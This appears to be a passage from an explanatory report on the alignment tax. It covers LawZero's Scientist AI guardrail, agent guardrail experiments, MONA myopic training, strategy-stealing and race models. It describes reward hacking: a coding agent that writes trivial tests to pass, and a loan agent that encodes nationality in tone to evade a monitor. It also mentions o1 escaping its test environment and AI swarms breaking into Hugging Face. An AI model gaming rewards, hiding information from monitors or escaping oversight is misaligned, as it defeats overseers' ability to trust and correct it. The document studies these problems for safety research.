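Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors proposed a more specific design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has one component that generates explanations of the data and another that uses them to assign probabilities to possible answers. It could help with scientific research, including research on safer AI, and check the actions that other AI systems propose. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

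*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, which begins by labelling the training text to separate facts from claims. If a company says on its website that its servers are secure, the text becomes a record that the company claimed this. The central model, the Predictor, then has to estimate whether the claim is true instead of learning to repeat it. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from what people write without picking up their goals.

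The Predictor can answer a question immediately, or an Explainer can first suggest possible explanations, *z*. The Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely the answer *X* would be if it were true, then averages:

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) *P*(*X* | *z*)

Suppose somebody logs in to a company's network from an unusual country, and a defender asks whether the account will copy customer records tonight. The Explainer generates two possible explanations, that a criminal has stolen the password or that the employee is travelling. The Predictor assigns a probability of 20% to theft and 80% to travel. It also assigns copying a probability of 60% if the password was stolen and 1% if the employee is travelling. The overall probability of copying is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 12.8%.

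If the Predictor's immediate answer is 3%, at least one of its estimates must be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that such a system's answers depend on how someone breaks up the question. An attacker could therefore describe a harmful action in whatever way produces the lowest risk estimate. LawZero's training method penalises these inconsistencies.

The training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast leads customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true after release, they might get a system that makes forecasts to bring events about. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training on a fixed set of data. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but nothing in its training favours answers with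 particular effects.

To check an agent, a separate program asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is with and without the proposed action. It calculates

increase in risk = logit *P*(harm | action) − logit *P*(harm | no action)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks the action if the increase reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would allow an action that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.7, but block one that raises it from 1% to 10%, an increase of 2.4.

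### How strong is the safety argument?

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The main theorem behind this claim is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The researchers group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

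The proof is only a few lines long. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues can't calculate either in practice. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a dangerous Predictor has to make 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all 10,000 being wrong would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem.

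However, a model's errors often have a common cause. If the Predictor doesn't recognise a new kind of malware, it may misjudge every instance, so thousands of errors could be almost as likely as one. A defender has to account for honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which the safety argument excludes.

The argument is that honesty and accuracy go together within this design, given enough data and computing power. It does not show that a Predictor would be as capable as the best agent. A competitor that also uses reinforcement learning could still be more capable.

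### What exists so far

LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, as The Logic reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The July 2026 paper gives requirements for labelling the training data but not a complete method. It reports no experiments and leaves testing to future work. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

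It is therefore unknown how much less capable a Scientist AI would be than an agent. This matters for its use as a guardrail, which Bengio said at the launch must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If giving up reinforcement learning made the Predictor much weaker than the agents it checks, it could miss the actions that most need blocking.

There is some evidence from ordinary language models doing a similar job. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had models predict the consequences of an agent's actions before it carried them out. They tried this on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. In the strictest version, the system sent an action back for revision if the forecast looked dangerous. In the table, each figure before the arrow is without forecasts, and the one after it is with the strict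 check. The office figures are scores out of 100, and the last column is a percentage:

| Agent | Office: following safety rules | Office: task completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

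All four agents followed the rules better in the office tasks, but only one became safer in the household. The strict check used 6.3 times as much text in the office tasks and 3.2 times as much in the household. If cost rises in proportion to text and prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, falling prices would offset the added cost in roughly 10 to 14 months for the office tasks and 6 to 9 months for the household. Anthropic's newest classifiers add about 1% to cost, but they only judge whether text is harmful and don't forecast consequences.

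Zhao and colleagues also found that the predictors missed many risky actions and were much worse at forecasting safety problems several steps ahead. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making an agent reconsider. None of these models had LawZero's training, which might produce better forecasts, but an agent would still have to use those forecasts properly.

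### Responding to an intrusion

Defenders can't put a guardrail, or a filter, on a hostile AI that somebody else controls. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have put a guardrail on the agents that probably broke into it, although OpenAI could have.

Against an outside attacker, a non-agentic system is useful mainly as an adviser. It can look for flaws, suggest countermeasures and estimate whether strange network traffic is an attack. It can also check the defender's own agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before anyone installs it.

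The more often an AI adviser has to wait for human approval, the more a defender loses by using it instead of an agent. Suppose an intruder has stolen an administrator's password, and the response takes eight steps, such as cancelling the password, disconnecting a laptop, searching other machines and restoring deleted files. The AI needs one minute for each step, and a person needs ten minutes to notice a request for approval, read the evidence and decide. An agent acting alone finishes in 8 minutes, while an adviser that waits for approval at every step takes 88. If the intruder needs an hour to reach the company's backups (real intrusions vary widely in speed), only the agent stops the attack in time.

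Faster AI widens the relative gap. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the agent needs 48 seconds, but the adviser still needs almost 81 minutes. Cheaper computation doesn't shorten the wait for expert approval, so using AI prices to convert this part of the alignment tax into a delay would be misleading. The wait also grows when many attacks happen at once. A hundred similar intrusions would require 800 approvals, or about 133 hours of expert time.

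The defender can reduce the number of approvals. In general, the response takes

*T* = *nm* + *kh*

where *n* is the number of steps, *m* the AI's time for each, *k* the number of approvals and *h* the time per approval. Approving the whole plan at once takes 18 minutes in total, but the later steps may depend on what the earlier ones find. A better compromise might be to let software carry out easily reversible steps immediately and ask a person about the rest. If only two steps need approval, the response takes 28 minutes, still fast enough to protect the backups.

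If the guardrail blocks a step during an intrusion, doing nothing leaves the intruder in the network. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe default, but they acknowledge that a system that acts needs some other cautious default. For a company, that might mean isolating the affected machine, though even this could be dangerous in a hospital.

Waiting matters much less in slower work. If a month-long search for software flaws requires the same eight approvals, they take 80 minutes, or about 0.2% of the month. A non-agentic adviser could therefore be nearly as useful as an agent for strengthening defences before an attack, even if it's far too slow to respond during one.

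### Does a predictor in a loop become an agent?

Software that carries out the adviser's suggestions brings back much of what Karnofsky wanted to avoid. A short program could query the Predictor for the action most likely to remove the intruder, carry it out, feed the result back and repeat. The program and the Predictor together are an agent, even though nobody trained the Predictor to be one.

Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any agency to be in the surrounding program, where people can read and audit its goals, while the Predictor remains honest and has no preference about the outcome. The program may search databases or run code, subject to the guardrail. If the program includes a learned component for choosing tools, developers should reward that component for improving the Predictor's accuracy, not for effects on the world. They leave the design of a full agent for later,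 and warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the incentives they are trying to remove.

This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, but a visible goal can also be dangerous. A program told to minimise the chance that an intruder remains might choose to erase every machine. The guardrail should catch such an obvious failure. Subtler ones are harder to catch, because a program that picks whichever of thousands of actions looks best will tend to find ones the Predictor has misjudged. The guardrail relies on the same Predictor, so an error that makes an action look effective could also make it look harmless.

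A deeper disagreement is whether a very capable system can be free of goals at all. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio could attribute this to reinforcement learning, which the Scientist AI avoids. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. LawZero tries to prevent this by separating claims from facts, but only experiments on powerful models can show whether that works.

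Even if putting the Predictor in a loop works, it may not make the Predictor as strong as a trained agent. The Predictor would avoid most of the waiting for human approval, but it would never have practised long tasks by trial and error. Like an imitator, it might fail by making too many small mistakes along the way.

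## Does training a system to look only one step ahead make it weaker?

Reinforcement learning gives an agent practice at long tasks, but it also reinforces any long plan that scores well, including plans its developer would have forbidden. One compromise is myopic training, in which developers still use reinforcement learning but train the system only on the reward for its present step, regardless of what happens afterwards.

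Much of what people fear from a misaligned AI, such as copying itself to another server, saving up money or behaving well to win its operators' trust, would benefit it only later. If training never passes later rewards back to such steps, the system has no incentive to learn them. But useful preparation, such as backing up a database before an attack, also helps only later, so a system trained this way may plan badly.

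### Two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the agent to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … = Σ *γ*^*t* *r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the reward *t* steps from now, and *γ* is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Setting *γ* to zero leaves only *r*₀, which is the myopic objective.

Suppose an agent monitors a company's network and gets a daily reward for raising few false alarms. It could spend today disabling a noisy sensor, losing 1 point today but gaining half a point every day afterwards. With *γ* = 0.9, the later gains are worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 points, so ordinary training reinforces disabling the sensor. Myopic training counts only the lost point and discourages it. But myopic training would also discourage making a backup if the agent lost 1 point today by doing so.

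### Adding an overseer's judgement

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, looked for a way to keep the useful preparation. Their method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent one step at a time but adds a reward for how promising the step looks:

*r*(MONA) = *r*(immediate) + *r*(approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI, but it has to judge the step without seeing its results.

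In the network example, an overseer who understands backups might give 2 points of approval for making one, for a total of +1. If the overseer sees no point in disabling the sensor, that step gets no approval and its total stays at −1. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the step as a trick, since people may be unable to recognise the tricks of an AI much more capable than they are.

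Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, so it has no reason to spend several steps preparing to exploit a flaw in the scoring. It still has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. It might also pursue long-term aims it acquired some other way, since MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates.

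### Three test environments

The researchers built three environments in which cheating takes more than one step. In each, they used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. The only difference was whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the coding environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests from a description of a programming problem. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, with no instruction to consider thoroughness. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. The ordinarily trained model earned a high reward but did badly on separate tests written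 to a higher standard. The MONA version earned less reward but did better on the separate tests.

This result depends partly on the scoring model. David Lindner, one of the paper's co-authors, said on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025) that the model probably gave thorough tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. If trivial and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer the thorough ones. But ordinary training with the same scoring model still produced the cheat.

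In the loan environment, Gemini summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

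Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score without triggering the monitor. The agent had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and got much the same result, so the monitor wasn't what drove the agent to hide the information.

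The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, which earns one point, and the game ends when the camera sees this. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole, which earns two points. Each move carries a small penalty. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates of each behaviour from data that Google DeepMind had released. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to no cheating and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. An agent that cheated in every game at the start of training also stopped cheating under MONA.

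MONA lowered the measured reward in all three environments but improved performance on the intended task. A defender needs that performance, so by that standard the alignment tax here was negative. However, the researchers chose these environments because the reward was easy to exploit. If a reward measures exactly what people want, as winning does in Go, short-sighted training can't beat perfect long-term training and will usually do worse.

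### What happens with a worse overseer

The overseer in Camera Dropbox was unrealistically good, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best version never cheated but did the intended task in only 11.9% of games.

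The apparent large loss of capability may be due to short training. The agents had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether MONA prevented cheating or the training was too limited to teach the agent anything.

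Farquhar and colleagues found that an inaccurate overseer was less of a problem if training looked several steps ahead instead of one. But when training looked too far ahead, the system cheated again. Training could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes. In a real task, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest harmful plan would take.

### Plans the overseer can't follow

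A MONA agent can be better than its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would never have thought of. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that an agent might also explain a new strategy to its overseers, or work at a speed and scale that people can't.

The paper proves a modest version of this claim. Let *V*(expert) be the total reward an expert can expect from a given position. If the overseer approves each step according to how well the expert would do afterwards, then

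*V*(MONA) ≥ *V*(expert)

Suppose a Go player would choose a move with a 55% chance of winning, having overlooked one with a 60% chance. The agent considers every move, so it would pick the better one, while a system trained to imitate the player would repeat the player's choice. The proof assumes perfect training and accurate estimates of the expert's prospects.

But in the same example, some moves are brilliant only if the player finds the right continuation. If the expert wouldn't find that continuation, the expert's chance of winning after the move is low, so the agent learns to avoid the move. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but turned out to be excellent. They think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

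Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this might be too pessimistic. Commentators found move 37 strange but didn't dismiss it, and many of the new openings that Go programs discovered make sense once a person looks about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would be a good experiment because it would measure the loss in capability in a game where nobody disputes the score.

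Giving the overseer better information can also undo the protection. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of Gemini finish the task after each summary, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. A prediction market could fail similarly if traders noticed the hidden signal and bet on a high score. Filan described the general danger: an overseer may be able to tell that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. For example, the overseer might correctly predict that a company proposed by an agent will make large profits, but not that the profits will come from fraud.

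### Rewarding steps or final answers

Developers can also reward individual steps without making training myopic. In outcome supervision, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while in process supervision it depends on whether each step of the reasoning is sound.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a checker, a model that judges another model's solutions to mathematics problems. A checker trained on final answers learns to approve flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Under process supervision, the checker instead learns from people's judgements of every step. This improved performance by about 8%, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also safer, because it rewards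 reasoning that people endorse. Since the safer method also performed better, they said it had a negative alignment tax, but they warned that the result might not hold outside mathematics.

The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about myopia, because step labels add information to training while myopic training leaves some out. In the coding and loan environments, ordinary training also rewarded the first step and still produced cheating, because the agent could get more reward by using the first step to set up the second.

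Despite Lightman and colleagues' result, developers have trained reasoning models since 2025 largely on final answers, probably in large part because checking every step takes so much human time. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but if a model writes a million solutions of 20 steps each, and a person needs ten seconds per step, checking the steps takes about 56,000 hours. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new solutions, so people's labels on earlier ones soon stop being enough.

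A developer can train a second model to judge the steps instead, but the first model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this a serious problem when learned judges supply the rewards. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) notes that step rewards may be harder to exploit in some ways but can also teach a model to disguise its reasoning. A model has much less to exploit when its reward depends on comparing its answer with a known correct one.

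Rewarding final answers also lets a model discover ways of reasoning that a human judge might have marked down. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics this way. None of this contradicts Lightman and colleagues, who used step rewards to improve a checker of finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Short repairs and long campaigns

The extent to which myopia weakens a defender depends heavily on how much work fits into one step. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. A developer might let an agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

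Fixing a software flaw can easily fit into one such step. An engineer can read the change, run the program's existing tests and check that the known attack no longer works. The agent might cheat within the step by blocking only that attack, much as the coding agent sometimes wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test. Trying variations of the attack would catch many of these incomplete fixes. Training the agent to look only one step ahead therefore probably makes it only slightly worse at this kind of work.

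Defending a network for months against a capable AI is harder. Some good moves look wrong at first, such as leaving an intruder connected to find out which other machines they control. An experienced defender would understand why that move is useful, so a MONA agent could learn it. But it wouldn't learn a strategy that no overseer understood, however well the strategy worked. An attacker who trains an AI on outcomes wouldn't face this restriction. Extra computation wouldn't necessarily make up the difference, because the defender would still need an overseer able to recognise the better plan.

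Ordinary training also has problems in long campaigns, because success is hard to measure. The disabled sensor is a crude version of a failure that Heath describes, in which a defensive system gradually narrows what it counts as an attack. Each adjustment is defensible and reduces false alarms, but together they leave the system unable to detect new methods of attack. A MONA agent might protect the network better while reporting worse numbers. Nobody knows yet how often that would happen, because the language models in the MONA experiments did only two-step tasks.

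The overseer judges actions during training, so a myopic agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each one during an attack. But those judgements cost money, and Lindner thought they would probably cost more than the computation that myopic training saves. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, because those systems could do only limited harm. The Hugging Face break-in has since weakened that reason.

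## How large a penalty can the defending side afford?

Most of the safer designs require a defender to use more computation, take more time or give up some ability to plan. A large enough advantage elsewhere can make up for this, and Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to think the defender might have one. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could do something analogous and gain similar influence.

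The name comes from game theory. In some board games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra piece is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move, then use the second player's method and win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such method. The proof doesn't show what the first player should do. Similarly, Christiano assumes only that aligned AIs have some strategy as good as the hostile AIs' strategy, not that they should copy it.

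Jessica Taylor, who developed the quantilizer, had used this idea in an argument about shares of influence. Suppose hostile AIs control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the hostile AIs. If all 100 groups, including the hostile AIs, are equally good at gaining influence, each should end up with the same amount on average. People would then keep 99% by keeping pace with the hostile AIs, without having to destroy them.

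### Where the assumption fails

Christiano allows for exceptions to the assumption, and four of them matter most to a defender. Aligned systems may cost more, people's goals may be harder to pursue, hostile AIs may make threats, and attack may be easier than defence.

The difference in goals seems the least serious. A hostile AI might want something simple, like having as many computers as possible, while people want many things that are hard to specify. But Christiano's assumption is about flexible influence, meaning resources such as money and computing power that are useful for almost any purpose. An aligned AI can accumulate these now and let people decide later how to use them.

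People may also care less about the distant future than a hostile AI does. Christiano thinks this would give unaligned AIs only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Both could be right, since an advantage that never grows may still be large.

Threats are harder to match. A hostile AI that doesn't care whether people live could threaten to release a pathogen unless people hand over a data centre. People who care about one another can't make an equally frightening threat in return, and controlling 99% of the world's resources doesn't help much if the other 1% is enough to make the pathogen. They could adopt a firm policy of never giving in, which would remove the reason to threaten them. But if the AI doesn't believe they'll stick to that policy, they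 may still have to choose between giving in and suffering the attack.

The assumption fails worst if attack is much easier than defence. Suppose a hostile AI's best plan is to kill nearly everyone in a single strike that nobody can block. People would gain nothing by copying that plan. The closest they could come is to destroy the hostile AI first, which would require knowing that it exists and where it is running. A small, hidden attacker could then beat a much larger defender, even if the alignment tax were zero.

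### Strategies people don't understand

Wei Dai also sees a conflict between competing successfully and being corrigible (accepting correction from people). A corrigible AI may defer to its users' mistakes as well as their wishes. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which prevents them from copying it.

Christiano answered that a user could ask an AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it, rather than give it a narrow instruction such as "start a car company". The AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources are useful would reflect everything unaligned AIs know. Wei Dai suspected him of treating users' preferences as narrow when arguing that the system is safe, and as broad when arguing that it is competitive. Christiano replied that he meant what users would want on reflection, not just what they say they want.

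An AI that acts on what its users would want on reflection is more competitive than a myopic agent, because it can carry out plans its users don't understand. A myopic agent's overseer has to recognise a good plan. But acting on users' reflective wishes also requires more trust, because the users are less able to tell whether the AI has judged those wishes correctly. Byrnes lists a more drastic option, in which friendly AIs that aren't corrigible defend the world.

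### Penalties on level and on growth

The remaining exception is the alignment tax, which can either lower a defender's strength once or slow its growth every year. The long-term effects of the two are very different.

Suppose aligned AIs control 90% of all resources and hostile ones control 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. If alignment makes the aligned AIs 10% less effective and both sides then grow equally fast, the ratio falls to 8.1 to 1 and stays there.

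If aligned systems instead need 1 + *T* times as much computation to do the same work, the ratio falls to 9/(1 + *T*). A defender that only has to match the attacker could tolerate a penalty *T* of up to 800%, while one that needs three times the attacker's strength could tolerate up to 200%. The penalty for doing without reinforcement learning on short problems, estimated earlier at 100% to 300%, would leave a ratio between 4.5 and 2.25. The penalty for writing exploits through Fable 5's safeguards, estimated at 2,300%, would leave a ratio below 0.4, making the defender weaker than the attacker at that task.

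Now suppose hostile resources grow at a continuous rate *g*, and aligned resources at (1 − *τ*)*g*, where *τ* is the fraction of growth lost to alignment. If the aligned share starts at *x*, the ratio after *t* years is

*x*/(1 − *x*) × e^(−*τgt*)

The aligned share falls to half when this equals 1, which happens after

*t* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) / (*τg*)

The table shows how many years this takes. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

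| Aligned share at the start | Growth lost | Resources double every year | Resources double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 31.7 | 10.6 |
| 90% | 50% | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 10% | 66.3 | 22.1 |
| 99% | 50% | 13.3 | 4.4 |

A defender with a 90% share would probably have time to respond to a 10% growth penalty, but not to a 50% one if growth is very fast. Starting with 99% instead of 90% roughly doubles the time available.

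Physical limits may also help the defender. To catch up with the defender, hostile resources must multiply by (*x*/(1 − *x*))^(1/*τ*), however fast they grow. If the defender starts with a 90% share, that is 81-fold with a 50% penalty but about 3.5 billion-fold with a 10% penalty. Growth would probably run into limits on energy or materials long before reaching a factor of billions, and the aligned side would then stop losing ground. If hostile resources can grow only 1,000-fold, a defender that starts with 90% can bear a penalty of up to 32% and still keep at least half. If they can grow a million-fold, the maximum penalty is 16%.

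A one-time delay, as in the earlier conversion of taxes into delays, lowers the level of capability at a given time but not its growth rate. Growth slows if the delay recurs with every new model. For example, if each generation of AI takes four months to build a successor twice as capable, adding two weeks of safety work to every generation slows growth by about 10%.

People's needs could slow growth much more. The world consumes roughly three-quarters of what it produces, while a hostile AI could reinvest almost everything. This gap would shrink if AI made people very rich. If output rose 1,000-fold and consumption rose tenfold, people would consume less than 1% of output. But people might also refuse to grow as fast as possible, for example because they don't want factories covering the Earth or even the moon, and better alignment methods wouldn't remove that penalty.

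### Numbers of copies

A side with more computing power can run more AIs, which can make up for each one being less capable. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no more intelligent than people could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together.

Karnofsky imagines a developer training a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

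The estimate depends on the ratio of training costs to running costs. If a system needs to reason at great length to match a person, each copy costs more to run, so there are fewer of them. But even a tenth as many would be a very large workforce.

Defenders can also run more copies of their AI. If each aligned copy does 20% less work than a hostile one, running 25% more copies makes up the difference, at least for work that is easy to divide. A modest loss of performance therefore matters little to a defender with plenty of spare computing power.

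Whether the copies are really aligned matters much more. As Karnofsky notes, having many AIs in different hands doesn't protect people if the AIs cooperate against them. If a third of the supposedly aligned AIs in the earlier example, holding 30% of all resources, turn out to be hostile, the aligned share falls from 90% to 60%, and the ratio from 9 to 1.5. A 500% tax would lower the ratio just as much. It can therefore be worth accepting a high tax for alignment that works. Christiano was particularly concerned that people would give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

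### Why developers might not pay

A penalty that the defending side as a whole can absorb may still be too large for a single company. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

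A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

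*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

This is the safest a leader can be if it wants to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of *e* = 1, the probability of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 40%.

With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
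| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is least likely when teams don't even know their own capability, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

The alignment tax affects the result through *μ*. When *μ* is high, differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by neglecting safety. If *μ* is 4 instead of 1, the probabilities in the first row fall to 0%, 8% and 23%. Reducing the tax therefore makes aligned systems stronger and also gives developers less reason to build unaligned ones.

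The model is very simple, with one race, one winner, and no customers, courts or defensive AI. It explains why companies that all want to avoid disaster might still take too little care, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

### What developers have done

Anthropic's safety policy has moved in the direction the model implies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

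Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would no longer be able to carry out safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both concerning models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This delay will last only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will delay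 until it does at least as well. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The first of these promises resembles the rule in the race model, where a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. This gap is serious because the pressure to neglect safety is greatest in such a race. But Anthropic's argument for the gap has some force, since the aligned share of resources falls if careful developers pause and careless ones don't.

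By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

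Anthropic committed to taking only one of Amodei's three steps alone, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The other steps, including limits on the pace of progress, require companies, and then governments, to coordinate. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to slow down and promised evaluators the same access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei doesn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

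Developers therefore seem willing to accept small taxes alone and larger ones if their rivals accept them too. Outside evaluators could make these agreements easier by checking whether each company keeps its promises. This needn't do the harm that information does in the race model, where teams learn about one another's capabilities but not their safety.

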